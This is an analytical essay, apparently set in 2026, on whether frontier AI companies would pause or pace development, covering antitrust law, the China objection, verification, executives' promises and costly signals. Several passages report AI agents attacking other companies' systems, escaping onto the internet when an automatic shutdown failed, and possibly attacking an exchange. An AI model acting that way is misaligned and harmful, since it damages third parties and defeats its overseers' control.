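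The forum post about collective action proposes a test in which each researcher would pledge to leave capability work for a set number of months if enough colleagues at every frontier lab made the same pledge. The organisers would keep the names secret until enough people had signed, so nobody would have to go first. Because participants could lose their jobs, and foreign staff could lose their visas, even a few hundred pledges would be stronger evidence than a thousand signatures on a request to the government.

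### The antitrust obstacle

American competition law makes a joint pause legally risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts usually apply the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But they treat some agreements as illegal "per se", without considering any justification. Agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example, and Felstead argues that a pact to stop developing and releasing models could look like one.

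Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but that company lawyers would have good reason to advise against testing this in court. A company that lost could have to pay triple damages. He also points out that the commitments, notifications and penalties that make a pause more likely to hold would help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

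Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the current name of Musk's AI business) on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for coordination and other chief executives responded favourably. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs claim the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, and that they want triple damages and an injunction. Their complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements, with no internal documents. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that it also cites the July statement by lab employees.

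The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they don't object to a company slowing down alone. On their reading of the law, a company is allowed to pause alone, which it can't afford in the model, but is not allowed to join the pause that would benefit everyone. The case also threatens conditional offers. If one company publicly says it would slow down when others do, and the others publicly welcome the idea, the plaintiffs call that an agreement. The companies could reply that they expressed support for a policy but did not commit to holding back any product.

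Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects the views of antitrust experts, most of whom oppose a special antitrust exemption but would welcome guidance from the authorities. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a specific plan. But such a letter would not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

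AI developers could also form a professional body, similar to a medical association, that forbids its members to build unsafe systems. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* argues that courts could judge such rules under the rule of reason, as long as the rules did not directly affect prices or output. A ban on unsafe methods might pass that test more easily than an agreement to stop all training for six months. An earlier Lawfare article suggested that Congress could copy the antitrust exemption for companies that share information about cybersecurity threats.

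The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect the companies from competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted their sincerity because they were seeking safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also calls the request "a ruse".

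This suspicion is reasonable, but a company that sincerely wanted to pause with its rivals would need the same legal protection, so the request alone doesn't show what the motive is. The scope of the request is better evidence. In September Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, which would give a company less opportunity to restrict competition than a broad exemption would.

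Despite the antitrust risk, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on all frontier labs on 3 September to immediately set up a pacing framework that they would negotiate jointly and that third parties could verify. Two weeks later, the consumers sued over what they saw as an agreement of this kind. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin.

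### The China objection

The US government's main objection to a pause is that Chinese developers would carry on. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters". Even if American companies could coordinate a pause among themselves, they would still face Chinese rivals outside the agreement.

Suppose the model includes a third developer that also has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and never pauses. If the two American companies pause together, the total risk falls from 14.3% to 8.8%, which is worth 55 to each. They should still pause unless each would lose more than 55 by letting the third developer gain ground. Someone who thinks falling behind China would be as bad as a catastrophe will put that loss far above 55 and reject the pause. People who disagree with Bessent mostly disagree about how bad and how likely losing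 the lead would be.

Supporters of pacing can also reply that slowing down would use up the American lead more gradually than stopping. Amodei thinks the Americans usually lead China by 6 to 12 months at most. If they stopped completely, that lead would be gone in 6 to 12 months. At three-quarters of their normal speed, they would lose three months of it each year, so it would last two to four years. They could also speed up again if China came too close.

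The calculation assumes that Chinese developers keep their present speed, which may be too pessimistic. In April, Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* cited a report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese efforts to copy their technology. If Chinese developers advance partly by copying American models, a slower frontier gives them less to copy. But pacing gives less time for safety research than a halt does. At three-quarters speed, the Americans would gain only four extra months for each year's worth of progress. Pacing therefore answers Bessent better than it answers people such as Lifland, who think making AI safe will take many years.

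Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks the United States and China could begin with a deal between themselves, without a worldwide agreement. That deal would remove the objection to one company stopping alone only if each government could check that the other was complying.

### Checking that the others have stopped

A joint pause can work only if each participant can find out whether the others have stopped. Favaro and Clark compare the problem with arms control and consider it harder in some ways. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and its inputs have many legitimate uses. A participant that cheats could take the lead. The United States and the Soviet Union verified compliance with their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but Favaro and Clark note that such verification systems took decades to build.

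The less often inspectors catch cheating, the larger the fine needed to deter it. In the two-company model, a company gains 10.6 by cheating on the joint pause, so a fine of 11 would be enough if inspectors caught every violation. If they caught only one in four, the fine would have to be more than 42. If Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman are right that knowing more about rivals' progress makes a race more dangerous, inspectors should also tell the other companies only whether training has stopped, and not how good the unfinished model is.

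Companies can't rely on each other's announcements to know when a pause has ended. OpenAI announced its October restart 22 days after it happened, so a rival that had agreed to pause for as long as OpenAI did, and had only OpenAI's public statements to go by, would have stayed paused for those extra 22 days.

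## What followed when executives called for a slowdown

A company's announcements don't reliably show when a pause has ended, but its executives' statements about slowing down might still help predict whether one will begin. In September 2026, the leaders of several rival developers agreed within hours that AI was advancing too fast. Their companies' conduct over the next twelve weeks is a test of how well such statements predict a pause.

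### Conditional talk before September 2026

Executives had talked about both racing and holding back since 2023:

- **February 2023:** Altman wrote that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power behind new models.
- **March 2023:** Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's letter, which asked every lab to pause together. He announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.
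- **May 2023:** Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It did not ask anyone to stop.
- **September 2025:** Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be a smaller risk for Meta than reaching superintelligence late.
- **January 2026:** An interviewer at Davos asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country also paused. He said he thought so.
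- **January 2026:** Amodei warned of what Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised as civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly. In the same essay he called even a substantial slowdown untenable.
- **June 2026:** Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.
- **July 2026:** Altman said developers might need to slow down voluntarily to give society a chance to catch up, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

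Hassabis and Anthropic made stopping depend on what others did, and Altman's 2023 remark assumed an agreement. A company that kept developing AI while its rivals did too would not break such a promise. Musk did not strictly contradict the letter he signed either, since the joint pause never happened, but he soon joined the race, so his signature was not a sign that he would stay out of it.

Altman's July remark came closest to predicting what a company would do, since OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning at about that time. But he made the remark after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, so he may already have known that a halt was likely.

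### What Amodei proposed

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. He wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" and gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face alarmed him. He thought that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents that was just as badly aligned might take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

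His plan had three steps, which become harder as they involve more parties:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. The evaluators check that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess training processes as well as finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments' help where the law makes this difficult.
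3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei did not insist that governments and companies take the steps in this order. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes how he ranked the possible agreements within the third step by difficulty. The most feasible was a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Getting rival powers to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves would be the hardest. He compared it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent. He wrote that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. Governments would have to define those speeds in numbers before anyone could enforce the limit.

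Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, whatever its rivals did. It promised evaluators desks, badges and company laptops. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the access would be permanent and match that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and that evaluators could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Amodei modeled the arrangement on banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. He also admitted a weakness in Anthropic's long safety reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted by the blogger Brittney Ball, 2026, in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

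Admitting evaluators was the easiest of the three steps, since a company can do it without slowing its training. But the other two steps depend on it, because rivals would want proof of any slowdown.

### Who agreed and who objected

Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would give evaluators similar access. Musk wrote "Dario is right", which did not commit his company to anything. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, points out that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres, so he had a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Amodei. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among those who agreed within hours. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers train on, disagreed.

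President Trump rejected the idea the next day. He blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears about things that "won't happen" and said that "whoever wins AI wins".

Other critics saw self-interest in the essay. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was arguing for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but questioned whether the industry should police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race, had been profitable for two quarters in a row, and was preparing to sell shares while claiming a potential market of $30 trillion.

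A freeze would help the company in the lead but hurt one trying to catch up, so this motive explains Amodei's position better than Musk's. Palihapitiya's version fits both men, because all established developers would benefit if new rules kept out newcomers and freely available models. His version does not explain why Anthropic would invite evaluators who could embarrass it, unless the company expected the gain in trust to outweigh the embarrassment.

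### Promises and deeds

| Company | What it or its leader said | What had followed by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Permanent access for outside evaluators | Embedded evaluators had started work |
| Anthropic | Capability gains must slow | Claude Fable 5.2 was on sale by 17 November; the company later announced a training delay and a pause in general releases |
| Anthropic | Government should be able to block unsafe models | Circulated a bill with a narrow blocking power, then publicly asked for a broader one |
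| OpenAI | Similar access for evaluators | METR and Redwood Research published a pilot review in October |
| OpenAI | The industry should pace the frontier | Halted training in September; released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November |
| OpenAI | No share offering in 2026 | None had taken place |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis supported Amodei's call | Gemini 4 was public; no training halt announced |
| xAI | "Dario is right" | No training halt announced |

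Anthropic kept its most specific promise. Amodei wrote in his November sequel that embedded evaluators had begun work. He also wrote that a White House accord on superintelligence had recommended similar steps for the whole industry. OpenAI's record on this point is weaker because a pilot review falls well short of a permanent team.

Anthropic's promise of publication without editorial control is harder to judge. METR's November assessment drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and on staff interviews, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Anthropic's redactions to the assessment seem to conflict with the promise, but METR began that work in mid-August, almost a month before Amodei made the promise, and may have agreed to other terms. The embedded evaluators' first reports under the new arrangement will provide more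 evidence.

The access still led to criticism that Anthropic probably would not have chosen to publicize. Two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, METR wrote that the company's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Companies continued to announce new models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra nine days before Amodei's first essay and GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after it. On 17 November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Claude Fable 5.2. In October, Google DeepMind reported results for Gemini 4 Argon, a version of its new model. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, the day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's recent gains. Self-improvement was the process Amodei most wanted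 to slow, and Hassabis had supported him.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced the strongest measures by any of the executives' companies since the September statements. It was delaying the pretraining of its next model and had moved dozens of technical staff from teams that build models to alignment, security and safeguards. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 others were following, including several senior leaders. The transfers may matter more than the six-week delay, since a company works more slowly while it is short of experienced researchers. Amodei described the first group's move as indefinite, though nothing prevents Anthropic from moving people back.

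Amodei also asked for more from the law than from his own company. He proposed requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one, while Anthropic is trying 14 days. The gap is what one would expect if he believes a rule is much less of a burden when rivals must follow it too.

Constantin reports that by then Anthropic had also said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Meeting the threshold did not oblige the company to delay while a careless rival was close behind, and Amodei presented the six weeks as voluntary.

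### Two share offerings

In September, OpenAI said it would hold off on going public that year while it continued its safety efforts. Without public shareholders, its managers can more easily accept a delay that hurts the next quarter's results. But the company also had commercial reasons to wait, since it was facing a Senate investigation and had recently disclosed that its agents had attacked other companies. Postponing an offering costs less than cancelling one, and it doesn't slow any training. The decision is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would accept a long pause.

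Anthropic went ahead with its share offering, which raised $81 billion, the largest on record. Its shares began trading on 19 November. That day, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Coxon was one of the speakers. A coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

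Anthropic announced the training delay 11 days later. A sceptic would point out that it already had the money by then, but it also had public shareholders who could sell if they disliked the news, and Amodei could not be sure how they would react. The shares rose 15.9% that day to $106.45, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. They had fallen below the offer price of $83 the week before.

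The buying does not show that investors like pauses, because some buyers may have cared more about a rumour than about the delay. Over the preceding weekend, people in the industry had passed around a claim that Anthropic had found a powerful new way to defeat encryption with AI. Anthropic had not confirmed it, and some experts doubted it. Investors may also have thought six weeks too short to matter. If markets do reward brief delays, outsiders should be less impressed by them, because a company that cared only about its share price would announce them too. Shareholders might react differently to a delay long enough to lose customers.

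### What companies told legislators

A company that wants everyone to slow down can show it by supporting a law that would require it. Companies had an early chance to do this with California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the state's attorney general could have sued to enforce it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk supported it, although it could have applied to his own models. That support is better evidence of his sincerity than his three-word reply to Amodei.

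Anthropic's position on blocking models changed several times in 2026. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed mandatory outside testing of the largest models for four kinds of risk, with government power to block deployment of any that posed unacceptable dangers. On the day of the September essay, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called for a national law "with the power to block the most advanced models that prove to be unsafe".

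Anthropic was privately circulating a weaker bill in Congress. After Politico published it on 16 October, The Next Web reported that the bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the bill would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it.

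In November, Amodei asked for considerably more. He wanted government agencies or licensed testers to examine models, and he wanted the law to block training as well as release when safety and security had not kept up with capabilities. He also wrote that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to set stricter rules in most areas.

The October draft is better evidence than any of the public statements of what Anthropic would have accepted at the time, because the company wrote it for legislators and did not expect the public to read it. Anthropic may have made the November proposals because it had changed its mind or because of the backlash. If its next draft includes the power to stop a training run, that should help show which.

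OpenAI has been less specific. Altman welcomed a federal framework for safety standards in September. Lotz reports that on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Those limits could be strict or almost meaningless, depending on who sets them. Alex Bores complains that OpenAI has worked against mandatory audits in the states. His complaint concerns actual bills, so it is better evidence of the company's position than a general welcome for standards.

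### Did progress slow?

METR's estimate of AI progress after the September calls showed no sign of a slowdown. On 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR estimated that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. If the calls had quickly changed what the companies did, capabilities might have started to grow more slowly by then.

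However, it doesn't show that the companies ignored their own advice, because they had done much of the work on the autumn's models before September. Anthropic's delay affects a model whose pretraining will not start before January, so METR cannot see the effect until Anthropic finishes that model and lets someone test it, well into 2027.

The period is also too short to show a slowdown. METR's estimate came 69 days after Amodei's essay. At a doubling every 3.6 months, a 20-hour horizon would grow to about 31 hours in that time. If every company had cut its speed by a quarter on the day of the essay, with immediate effect, the horizon would have reached about 28 hours. The choice of test tasks or the timing of a single release could hide a difference that small.

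METR's work inside Anthropic used the company's own data up to late October, so it was closer to current development. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason, and thought that much of the speed-up came from AI itself. It also found no shortage of computing power or data holding progress back. But the comparison covers a whole year, of which only about six weeks came after the essay, and METR warned that progress on messier tasks might be slower. Both findings show how fast the field was moving when the executives called for restraint, but neither shows whether the companies then slowed down.

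### The defence that the calls were for joint action

Anthropic and its rivals can reply that they called for a collective slowdown, and that a company doesn't contradict that call by continuing development until the others agree to slow down too. Joe Benton, who had publicly supported Coxon, made a similar point after leaving Anthropic. In an essay quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026), he wrote that safety researchers feel their companies are trapped in a race.

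The lack of a joint agreement is a reasonable defence for most of what Amodei asked for, since he promised only the first step unconditionally. It is a weaker defence for Altman, who said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety. If that is true, the lack of an agreement cannot excuse everything OpenAI has left undone since.

An insincere executive could use this defence as easily as a sincere one, because neither would slow down before the others did. They should differ in how hard they work to bring about the joint slowdown. A sincere executive will let outsiders check the company's conduct, support laws that could bind it, and say exactly what rivals would have to do before it stopped. Anthropic has done a good deal to open itself to outside checks, but its private draft bill counts against it on support for binding laws. OpenAI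 has promised more in both areas than it has yet delivered. Musk and Hassabis voiced support in September, but there is little other evidence on either man except that their companies kept developing new models.

The executives' statements were a better guide to what companies later did when they named a specific action that a company could take by itself. Someone who read Amodei's essay in September could have predicted that evaluators would be working inside Anthropic by winter. The same reader would probably not have predicted the training delay, because Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting model training.

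## What would show in advance that a company would stop

Outsiders can check within weeks whether a company has let evaluators into its offices. A promise to stop training is harder to judge because years may pass before the company has to keep it. Suppose two frontier developers both publish the sentence "We will halt training if we cannot keep our models safe." One means it, while the other expects to amend the policy if a halt ever looks likely. Both benefit immediately because the promise reassures customers, recruits and legislators, and neither has to give anything up until a dangerous model exists. Williams and Freund count 12 companies with safety frameworks, so having one no longer sets a developer apart.

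Better evidence comes from actions that an unwilling company would lose too much by imitating. Here, a company is willing if it would halt its frontier training long enough to let a close rival take the lead. Sceptics say this kind of halt will never happen.

### Four kinds of costly signal

Political scientists met the same problem when they studied governments. A government that would fight for an ally and one that is bluffing can make identical threats. Quek (2021), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, starts from the point that people cannot credibly reveal what they privately know or intend when others know they have a reason to misrepresent it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University applied Quek's four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). The four differ in when the sender pays and in whether its later conduct changes the bill:

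- **Tying hands:** the sender pays later, and only if it breaks its word. A public commitment to test AI models is one of CSET's examples. Anthropic's old pledge to pause worked this way, because breaking it would have damaged the company's reputation.
- **Sunk costs:** the sender pays at once, whatever it does afterwards. A company might build an expensive facility for testing models.
- **Installment costs:** the sender keeps paying in the future, whatever it does. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.
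- **Reducible costs:** the sender pays at once but can recover some of the money, depending on what it does later. CSET's example is investment in models whose workings people can interpret. The company spends more now and saves some of it when it has to find a fault.

Spending money does not by itself show which companies would stop. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that an aggressive state has at least as much to gain from being trusted as a restrained one, so it will pay the same sunk and installment costs and bide its time. AI developers face similar incentives. OpenAI's monitoring is good evidence that the company wants to catch escaping agents, which have already damaged its own systems, but a company that would never accept a long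 halt would want to catch them too. Costs that depend on what a company does later are better evidence, because a company that intends to keep its promise expects to avoid them or get the money back.

Outsiders can also misjudge how much a company loses by holding back a model. Amodei has said that holding back Claude in 2022 lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. But in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus argues that companies have repeated a routine of "scare, hype, release" for seven years. If he is right, withholding a model can be good publicity, and even a company unwilling to pause for safety would gladly do it. A company loses more by delaying when a rival is ready to take its customers. OpenAI was ready in 2022, so Anthropic lost more than a company with a clear lead would lose from a similar delay.

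### Why sincere promises lapse

A company can break a promise it intended to keep. Patell and Guest describe two ways this happens to states, and both apply to companies.

One problem, called the power shift problem, is that the gains from breaking a commitment can grow until they exceed a penalty that seemed large when the commitment was made. Suppose that breaking a promise to halt would cost a developer $5 billion in lost trust, and that halting would cost it $2 billion. The developer would keep the promise. Three years later its models earn ten times as much, so halting would cost $20 billion, while breaking the promise would still cost about $5 billion. Its managers may be just as honest as before, but the company would now be $15 billion better off if they broke the promise. The penalty could even shrink, because part of it is the risk that alarmed researchers will resign, and a company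 whose models do most of its research can replace them more easily.

The other is the type shift problem, in which the decision-makers are replaced or come to want different things. If the leaders who made a promise have a 15% chance each year of leaving or changing their minds, the promise has about a 61% chance of lasting three years. Leaders can change their minds in good faith. Anthropic's leaders withdrew their promise in February after concluding that halting alone could make the world less safe, and they may have sincerely believed the opposite in 2023.

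Patell and Guest suggest that governments keep talking to their adversaries, partly because each round of diplomacy provides new evidence of what the other side wants. Observers of AI companies also need new evidence, since a sacrifice a company made in 2023 mostly shows what its leaders wanted then. Arrangements that bind future managers, or whose penalties grow with the company's revenue, should remain useful as evidence for longer.

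### How far the evidence should move an observer

If 200 out of 1,000 developers were willing to make a costly halt, an observer who knew nothing else about a given developer should put the chance that it is willing at 20%.

Now suppose that 90% of the willing developers and 80% of the unwilling ones would publish a policy promising to stop. Then 180 willing and 640 unwilling developers would publish one, so a developer with such a policy has a 22% chance of being willing, only slightly higher than the 20% chance before considering the policy.

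Suppose instead that a company does something that 50% of willing companies would do but only 10% of unwilling ones. The companies that do it would include 100 willing and 80 unwilling ones, which raises the estimate to 56%. Although half of the willing companies never do it, it is much better evidence than the policy because willing companies are five times as likely as unwilling ones to do it.

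By the same numbers, only 20 willing developers would fail to publish a policy, compared with 160 unwilling ones, so a missing policy should lower the estimated chance that a developer is willing from 20% to 11%. Refusing to publish a policy therefore reduces a developer's credibility much more than publishing one increases it.

Two acts of the stronger kind would raise the estimate to 86% if they were independent. They often won't be, because an unwilling company trying to impress legislators may do several such acts at once. If half of the developers that did the first act also did the second, among willing and unwilling companies alike, the second act would add no evidence and the estimate would stay at 56%.

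Nobody knows the real percentages, but observers can still ask how much more likely a willing company would be than an unwilling one to produce any given piece of evidence.

### Conditions for restarting

A developer could announce, before any halt, what result would allow work to resume and who would judge it. A company unwilling to stop could announce a vague condition without risk, but a precise one with an outside judge might keep its work halted for months.

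No frontier developer has published a pass mark in advance. OpenAI came closest in September, but it set its condition only after it had stopped. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparedness work on recursive self-improvement, wrote only that the most capable models would stay off "until we have hardened our systems further", as Kahn reports. During the August halt, online commenters had asked what evidence would show the public that the hardening was complete, according to 刘.

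A developer could reasonably object that it does not yet know the right test. The forum post *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab* proposes that a company's leaders regularly publish their current thinking on how to recognise a dangerous level of capability, with a margin of error, and state that it is not binding. A company unwilling to stop could publish such statements too, but if it raised its stated danger level every time a new model came near it, readers could see the pattern and ask for an explanation.

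### Who has the power to stop

The same post proposes giving the decision to pause to a board or similar body instead of the executives. Its members would own no equity in the company, understand the main arguments about AI risk, and have the technical knowledge to judge frontier models. An executive with a large shareholding has a strong personal reason to look for arguments for continuing. A company unwilling to pause would not want to give the decision to people who own no shares, because they might decide to stop.

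None of the leading developers has given such a body the main responsibility for halting training. At OpenAI and Anthropic, executives make that decision.

Outsiders can learn who has formal authority from a company's charter and, if it is publicly traded, its filings, but that authority can prove weak in practice. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, most of whose members held no equity, dismissed Altman after losing confidence in his candour. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Although that dispute was not about halting a training run, a board that ordered a long halt could face the same threat from employees whose shares were losing value. It therefore also matters whether executives can replace the board's members, and whether the board sees test results before executives summarise them.

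Yicai reported in August that Anthropic planned to give its founders extra voting power before selling shares to the public, so that they could resist pressure from shareholders. That power would protect the founders whether they wanted to stop development or refused to.

A smaller step would be to pay the employees who assess risk in cash instead of shares. At an assumed $600,000 each, paying 100 employees would cost $60 million a year. A large developer could easily afford this whether or not it was willing to stop, so it would be weak evidence that the company would stop. It would still make those employees' findings easier to trust.

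### Practising a halt

A developer could also order a real training run to stop as a drill and publish how long it took. This would test whether the company can stop when it wants to. It would provide little evidence that the company is willing to stop, because any frontier developer could afford the drill. Six idle hours on 20,000 chips would cost $360,000 at $3 per chip per hour.

The only stopping times OpenAI has published come from a real emergency, the September escape. TechSpot reported that the automatic shutdown failed during that incident. A drill might have exposed the fault before a model escaped onto the internet.

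Drills help most at companies that are already likely to order a stop. Suppose drills raise the chance that such an order works in time from 70% to 95%. At a company with a 20% chance of giving the order, the overall chance of stopping in time would rise from 14% to 19%, compared with a rise from 63% to 86% at a company with a 90% chance of giving it.

A long halt needs different preparation, because thousands of people would need other work. A commenter on the forum post suggests that a company nearing its criteria for a pause should devote more than 10% of its work to safety and plan for the pause every day. During the pause, it should be able to use more than half of its computing power for safety and move more than half of its capability researchers to safety projects. The commenter thinks jumping straight from 2% to 50% would waste a lot of effort.

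This preparation is better evidence than a drill because it takes people off work that brings in revenue, and outsiders can follow some of it through hiring and staff moves. Anthropic's transfers to safety and security teams in the autumn are a modest example. Another commenter doubts that a frontier lab could make the change, since its employees would have the habits, business deals and financial incentives to resume scaling. If that is right, observers should ask what the transferred researchers are working on, because a company could halt training while those researchers prepared methods for its next run.

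### Outsiders who can look and publish

Evaluators inside a company can make it harder for the company to quietly skip a promised halt. Alaga and Schuett suggest giving a third party the right to read documents, interview employees and attend meetings. They also suggest a whistleblower programme through which employees could report a broken commitment to an auditor or regulator. Anthropic has gone further than any other developer by letting evaluators in and promising not to control what they publish.

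A company that expects to break its promises has more to lose from outside evaluation than one that expects to amend them openly first. A company can also withdraw evaluators' access when they become inconvenient. Their access would be stronger evidence if their contract ran for several years and allowed them to announce any restriction on their work. Williams and Freund think that Anthropic could have helped suitable review organisations to grow by committing to work with them. Until such reviewers exist, they write, the company is "grading its own homework".

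Some outsiders investigate AI companies without their permission. Transluce, an independent AI research firm, said that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, Kahn reports. OpenAI had disclosed a different escape from the same weekend but did not respond to questions about this one. Transluce also said that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website, which OpenAI had not confirmed, according to Condon. Such investigators can find activity that reaches the public internet, but they can't replace evaluators inside the company because they can't see whether a training run continues after the company has promised to stop it.

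### Contracts that leave room for delay

A developer that promises customers a new model by a certain date makes halting more expensive. It could instead write contracts that let it delay a model for safety reasons without paying a penalty. Customers would probably ask for a discount, and investors who accepted similar terms might pay less for their shares.

Such a clause is a reducible cost, like Quek's example of a government building bomb shelters, which are expensive in peacetime but reduce losses in a war. A delay clause similarly costs a company money in normal times but saves it money during a halt. Suppose the clause requires a 2% discount on $20 billion of yearly sales, or $400 million, and would save $3 billion in penalties during a halt. On financial grounds alone, it is worth buying only if the company thinks it has more than a 13% chance of halting that year. Buying it would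 therefore be some evidence that the company considers a halt that likely.

Customers can read their own contracts, and a listed company may have to disclose the most important terms. No frontier developer has publicised a clause of this kind, though one would relieve real pressure. Some of OpenAI's investors were already disappointed when it announced its August halt. 刘 reports that its quarterly revenue had risen 18% to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and Anthropic was earning far more.

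Employees with shares are investors too. The forum post proposes telling every new employee that the company's default plan is to pause at some point, and that their equity might then lose most of its value. This would be easy to do, and over several years it could drive away people who would fight a pause and leave the board less vulnerable to an employee revolt like the one in 2023.

### Money that a company would lose

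The most direct way for a company to make a promise believable is to arrange to lose money if it breaks the promise. In an escrow arrangement, an independent party holds a deposit and returns it only if the depositor keeps an agreement. A developer could deposit several billion dollars and lose the money if an outside evaluator found that it had kept training after its own condition for stopping was met. Only a company willing to stop would expect to get its deposit back. No developer has tried such an arrangement.

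Patell and Guest consider escrow promising for states but identify three difficulties, which would also affect companies:

1. The holder has to return the deposit at some point, and a patient cheat can wait until then. Patell and Guest suggest depositing something the owner can keep using indefinitely, such as AI chips in another country that would seize or destroy them after a breach. A developer could similarly agree that its data-centre landlord will cut the power if an evaluator reports one.
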